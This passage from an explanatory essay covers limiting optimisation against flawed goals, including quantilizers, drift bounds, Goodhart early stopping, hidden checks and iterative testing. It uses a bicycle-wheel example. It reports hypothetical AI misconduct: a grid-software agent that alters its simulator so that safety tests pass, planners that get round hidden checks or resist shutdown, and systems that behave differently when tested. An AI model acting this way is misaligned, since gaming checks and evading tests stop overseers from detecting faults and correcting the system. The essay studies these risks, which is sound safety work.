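The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. In the table, the ordinary wheel scores zero under every weight, so the program defaults to it when the right weight is uncertain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously. A different baseline could lead the program to choose a different wheel.

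### Staying close to ordinary designs

When Bob was planning Alice's journey, he first thought of a taxi and a train. *Don't Over-Optimize Things* explains that these came to mind because they are common, and they are common because they usually work well. A harder search ignores this unspoken knowledge. The essay suggests spending perhaps 3 to 30% of the time working out what the task is for, and sometimes searching less hard. Bob could take the first option that is good enough, or collect several good ones and choose by feel.

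The essay still recommends hard optimisation when the goal is very clear, as in the final of a chess tournament, or when the best options may be hundreds of times better than the rest. Hard optimisation is also a good way to generate ideas, as long as nobody is committed to using the winning option.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, turned the idea of a limited search into a precise rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by the written score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.01, the rider's program picks at random from the lightest 1% of ordinary wheels that hold 100 kg.

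Suppose one ordinary wheel in 10,000 is dangerous in a way the score ignores, so that a million wheels include 100 dangerous ones. The lightest 1% is 10,000 wheels, and even if they included all 100 dangerous ones, the program would pick a dangerous wheel only 1% of the time. In general, a quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely to produce any given outcome as a random choice from the ordinary range, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times as high. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the written score. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit, because it will always pick a dangerous wheel if that wheel is the lightest.

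A smaller q gives a lighter wheel but a weaker guarantee. If the weights of ordinary wheels follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 g and a standard deviation of 100 g, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction q | Average weight of the chosen wheel | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any ordinary wheel) | 1,000 g | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 825 g | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 733 g | 1% |
| 0.001 | 663 g | 10% |
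| 0.0001 | 604 g | 100% |

The first tenfold increase in possible risk saves 175 g, but the last saves only 59 g.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the ordinary designs. *when to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for wheels from a shop, but it would not hold for the simulated frames in *FRAMED*, most of which were too weak. Choosing from the lightest 1% of those frames could easily give a weak one every time.

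The guarantee can also fail when a program makes many separate choices, and MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a wheel is dangerous only if it combines a rare rim, a rare hub and rare spokes, and an ordinary builder picks each of these independently once in 100 times. The builder then makes a dangerous wheel once in a million times. A program that picks from the top 1% of whole wheels makes one at most once in 10,000 times. But a program that picks from the top 1% of rims, then of hubs, then of spokes could make one every time.

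Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified two conditions for the guarantee to hold. Ordinary designs must do reasonably well, on average, at whatever the score leaves out, and there must be a limit on how much better a design can be than its score suggests. Without that limit, a few excellent wheels could offset some terrible ones in the average, and copying ordinary designs without any selection would be the only strategy with a guarantee.

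Carey also tried quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty scores, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The optimisers exploited the scores in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the ones in the theory.

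One way to approximate a quantiliser is to sample many plans from a model that imitates people, then choose among the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system that takes a single sample is no more capable than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment on a Forethought newsletter.

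### Deciding how far to optimise

The penalty on drift that developers use when they train language models on human feedback is a softer limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study how much drift is safe if the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation, r, over ordinary behaviour. They prove that switching from ordinary to new behaviour improves the true reward by at least:

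r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(D − s²)

Here s is the average proxy score of the new behaviour, in standard deviations above the ordinary average, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. For a program that picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary wheels, D is 1/q − 1. If the scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9, which is a good proxy by most standards, the formula gives:

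| Wheels the program picks from | Average proxy score | Guaranteed change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| Best fifth | 1.40 | +0.64 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | +0.52 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | −1.78 |

The guarantee is strongest for about the top fifth of wheels, though the top 1% could still be better. If scores and true values together followed a bell curve, the top 1% would be 2.4 standard deviations better than average. But a correlation over all ordinary wheels is little evidence about the few at the very top, so it can't rule out that they are worse than average.

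Liu and colleagues train systems to maximise this guaranteed value. In five simulated environments, their systems had better worst-case results than systems trained with an earlier method that used a simpler penalty. The guarantee covers only behaviour that also occurs in the ordinary range, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad where nobody has any experience. So it doesn't cover a flat wheel or a new invention, even a brilliant one.

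In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion for very capable AI systems. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits to avoid these shutdowns and alters the simulator so the tests still pass, which makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. A random or incompetent agent would be safer because it could hardly get a change accepted.

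Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a very capable agent can be safe only if its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But they also prove that however little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will give a better result than an uninformed system, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Designers can't use this law to find the right amount of optimisation, and limiting an agent's abilities also limits how useful it can be. The main theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues consider a version with some generalisation and expect the amount of information needed to remain impractical.

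*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy reward. In its model, each way of behaving is a point in space, and a reward rises steadily in one direction, like the height of a tilted plane. The designer doesn't know the true reward's direction but believes it is within some angle θ of the proxy's.

At first, the optimiser can move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Later it reaches limits on what is possible and has to turn and move along them. If its path makes an angle a with the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos a times its fastest rate. The path could then be as much as a + θ away from the true reward's direction, where θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. If a + θ exceeds 90°, the true reward could be falling, so the designer should stop when the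 proxy is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest rate. For example, if θ is 30°, the threshold is half the fastest rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. In the other 80.7%, there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The proxies were random variations on the true reward, and a proxy that leaves out something important might cause falls more or less often.

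The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer believes, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rider has no obvious way to estimate this angle, because it depends on the conditions she forgot. A designer who can occasionally get an accurate measurement of the true value, such as an expert's judgement, has a better chance of a good result.

### Keeping some checks secret from the optimiser

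In machine learning, developers keep some data out of training, then use it to check whether a model has learned a real pattern or just the peculiarities of its examples. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen (2025) suggests doing the same with goals. The designer describes what she wants in several overlapping ways, gives the optimiser only some of the descriptions, and tests the result against the others.

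One of Gillen's examples is a request for hot coffee within five minutes. The hidden checks might be that the house has no loud noises, that the number of people in it stays the same, and that nobody nearby spends an unusual amount of money. A plan that fails one of these checks was probably exploiting a gap in the request.

The rider could ask for a light wheel that holds 100 kg and survives a drop onto its rim, without telling the program that she will also check whether the wheel withstands a sideways push and fits her bicycle's fork. The flat wheel would fail the hidden push test, and she would learn that her request is unsafe. She should then rethink the whole request rather than just add bracing. If she had included the push in the request, the program would have braced the wheel just enough to pass, and she would have learned nothing about what else was missing.

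The checks lose their value if she keeps adjusting the request until a wheel passes. If each bad request has a 10% chance of producing a wheel that passes by luck, ten bad requests have about a 65% chance of producing at least one such wheel.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, objected that there is no principled difference between exploiting a gap and finding a clever solution. He argued that people call a surprising plan clever if they like the result, so a system that blocks bad surprises will also block good ones. Gillen replied that the difference is whether the plan exploits a gap between the written goal and the real one. The hidden checks can detect this without blocking good ideas if they test only for things the designer wants.

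Byrnes then distinguished checks that describe what people want from checks that describe what they expect a solution to look like. He had no objection to the first kind, as long as a failure leads the organisation to rethink its specification, but the second kind rules out unexpected solutions. Gillen agreed, and admitted that the essay contained both. One of the coffee checks, for instance, is of the second kind because it requires the plan to use the kettle in the kitchen. The rider's checks should therefore require the rim to resist a sideways push, but not require the spokes to lean outwards, because an inventor might find another way to brace a wheel.

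Hidden checks work well with a wheel optimiser because it has no information about them. A more capable planner might predict that somebody will check its plan, which Gillen describes as the main flaw in the simple scheme. Such a planner would treat the checks as another obstacle to get past.

Gillen proposes giving an AI agent the goal of pursuing its task if the designer specified it correctly and shutting down otherwise. To find out whether the task was specified correctly, the agent simulates what it would do if it had only the task and knew of no checks, then runs the checks on that plan. Gillen says the agent has no reason to cheat, much as a patient who needs to know whether to take a medicine has no reason to fake the medical test. Another commenter doubted this, because an agent that prefers completing the task to shutting down might still try to make the plan pass. The scheme also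 depends on keeping all knowledge of the checks out of the simulation, and nobody has shown how to build it.

### Letting people choose

A rider can recognise some of what she wants more easily than she can describe it. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues study software that repeatedly shows a person four car wheels and uses their pick of the best one to choose the next four (*Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, 2026).

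Most of the wheels the researchers' software can draw are useless. Nine numbers define the shape of a spoke, and the researchers listed 2,450,000 combinations. They removed those with obvious geometric faults, such as spokes that stick out beyond the rim, and then simulated the rest under load. Only 30,502 combinations, or 1.2%, remained. The researchers trained a model on these to describe each wheel with five numbers instead of nine, so that the software would search mostly among sound shapes.

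Forty people then tried to find ten target wheels, making 20 choices for each. They got closer to the target for eight of the ten wheels with the five-number version, and saw fewer impossible shapes. The 200 choices took each person only about 18 minutes, at about 5.5 seconds per choice, but a computer can score many more wheels in that time.

The load test leaves out most of what happens to a wheel. It fixes the hub and applies an even pressure of one megapascal to the whole rim, towards the centre. Owaki and colleagues state that it doesn't cover cornering, impact, fatigue, heat, manufacturing errors or legal safety margins. It also sets no minimum strength, so a wheel passes if the software can calculate its stress and movement, whatever the values are. The researchers warn against treating a passing wheel as safe. They aimed to make the search easier, not to approve wheels.

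The people in the study were also matching a picture, so the results don't show whether the method finds wheels that people want. The method would probably help with appearance. A rider can see that a wheel is ugly or would be hard to clean, but not how it will behave in a corner or whether it will crack after a million turns. The screening has to deal with those problems before she chooses, so someone still has the difficult task of listing them. If the screening is too strict, it may also hide unusual wheels that she would have liked.

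### Building wheels and breaking them

The oldest method is to build the wheel and see what goes wrong. The rider can load a test wheel until it fails, look at the broken parts, change the request and try again. A failure on a test machine destroys one wheel and usually shows what was missing, even if she had never thought of it. If the flat wheel folds as she tightens its spokes, she can see that it needs bracing without knowing any theory of buckling.

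Testing becomes expensive when failures are rare. To be 95% sure that fewer than one wheel in 10,000 will fail, a designer would have to test about 30,000 wheels without a failure. People have in effect run this test on ordinary wheels by riding millions of them. This is another reason to stay close to ordinary designs, since the more a new wheel differs from them, the less she can infer about it from their record.

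In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth agrees that building, testing and fixing works well in most fields, and thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if it works there too. He is therefore more concerned with how it can fail.

One problem with training AI systems on human approval is that people reward the absence of visible problems. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail without any message, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while the customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks that training on human approval similarly fixes the faults people notice while favouring the ones they overlook.

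A wheel can't detect a test and behave differently during it, but selection can still leave hidden faults behind. If an inspector catches nine out of ten cracked rims, the remaining cracked rims are all ones that the inspector can't detect. The inspection is worthwhile because it greatly reduces the share of cracked wheels, but passing it again would not make the remaining cracked wheels any safer. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Wentworth mentions this deception as a well-known way for testing to fail, but considers simpler hidden problems more certain to occur.

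Testing can also miss a problem that nobody thinks to look for. Wentworth's fusion generator, for example, passes every test of its power output. Asking an AI system what to look for may not be enough. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. He could run a test, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand and mixing explosives at home.

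Other problems take too long to appear during a test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory engine test would not have revealed what lead does to people over decades. A wheelmaker can often speed up a slow test. At ten impacts a second, ISO's fatigue test of 750,000 impacts would take about 21 hours. But speeding up a test works only for wear that somebody already knows about and can reproduce.

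Finally, some failures are too harmful to allow even once. A rider can survive a bad wheel, and other people can learn from her accident. Wentworth worries about an AI system that becomes much more capable so quickly that its design has to be right the first time. Developers could then learn only from weaker systems, and would have to judge how far those lessons still applied.
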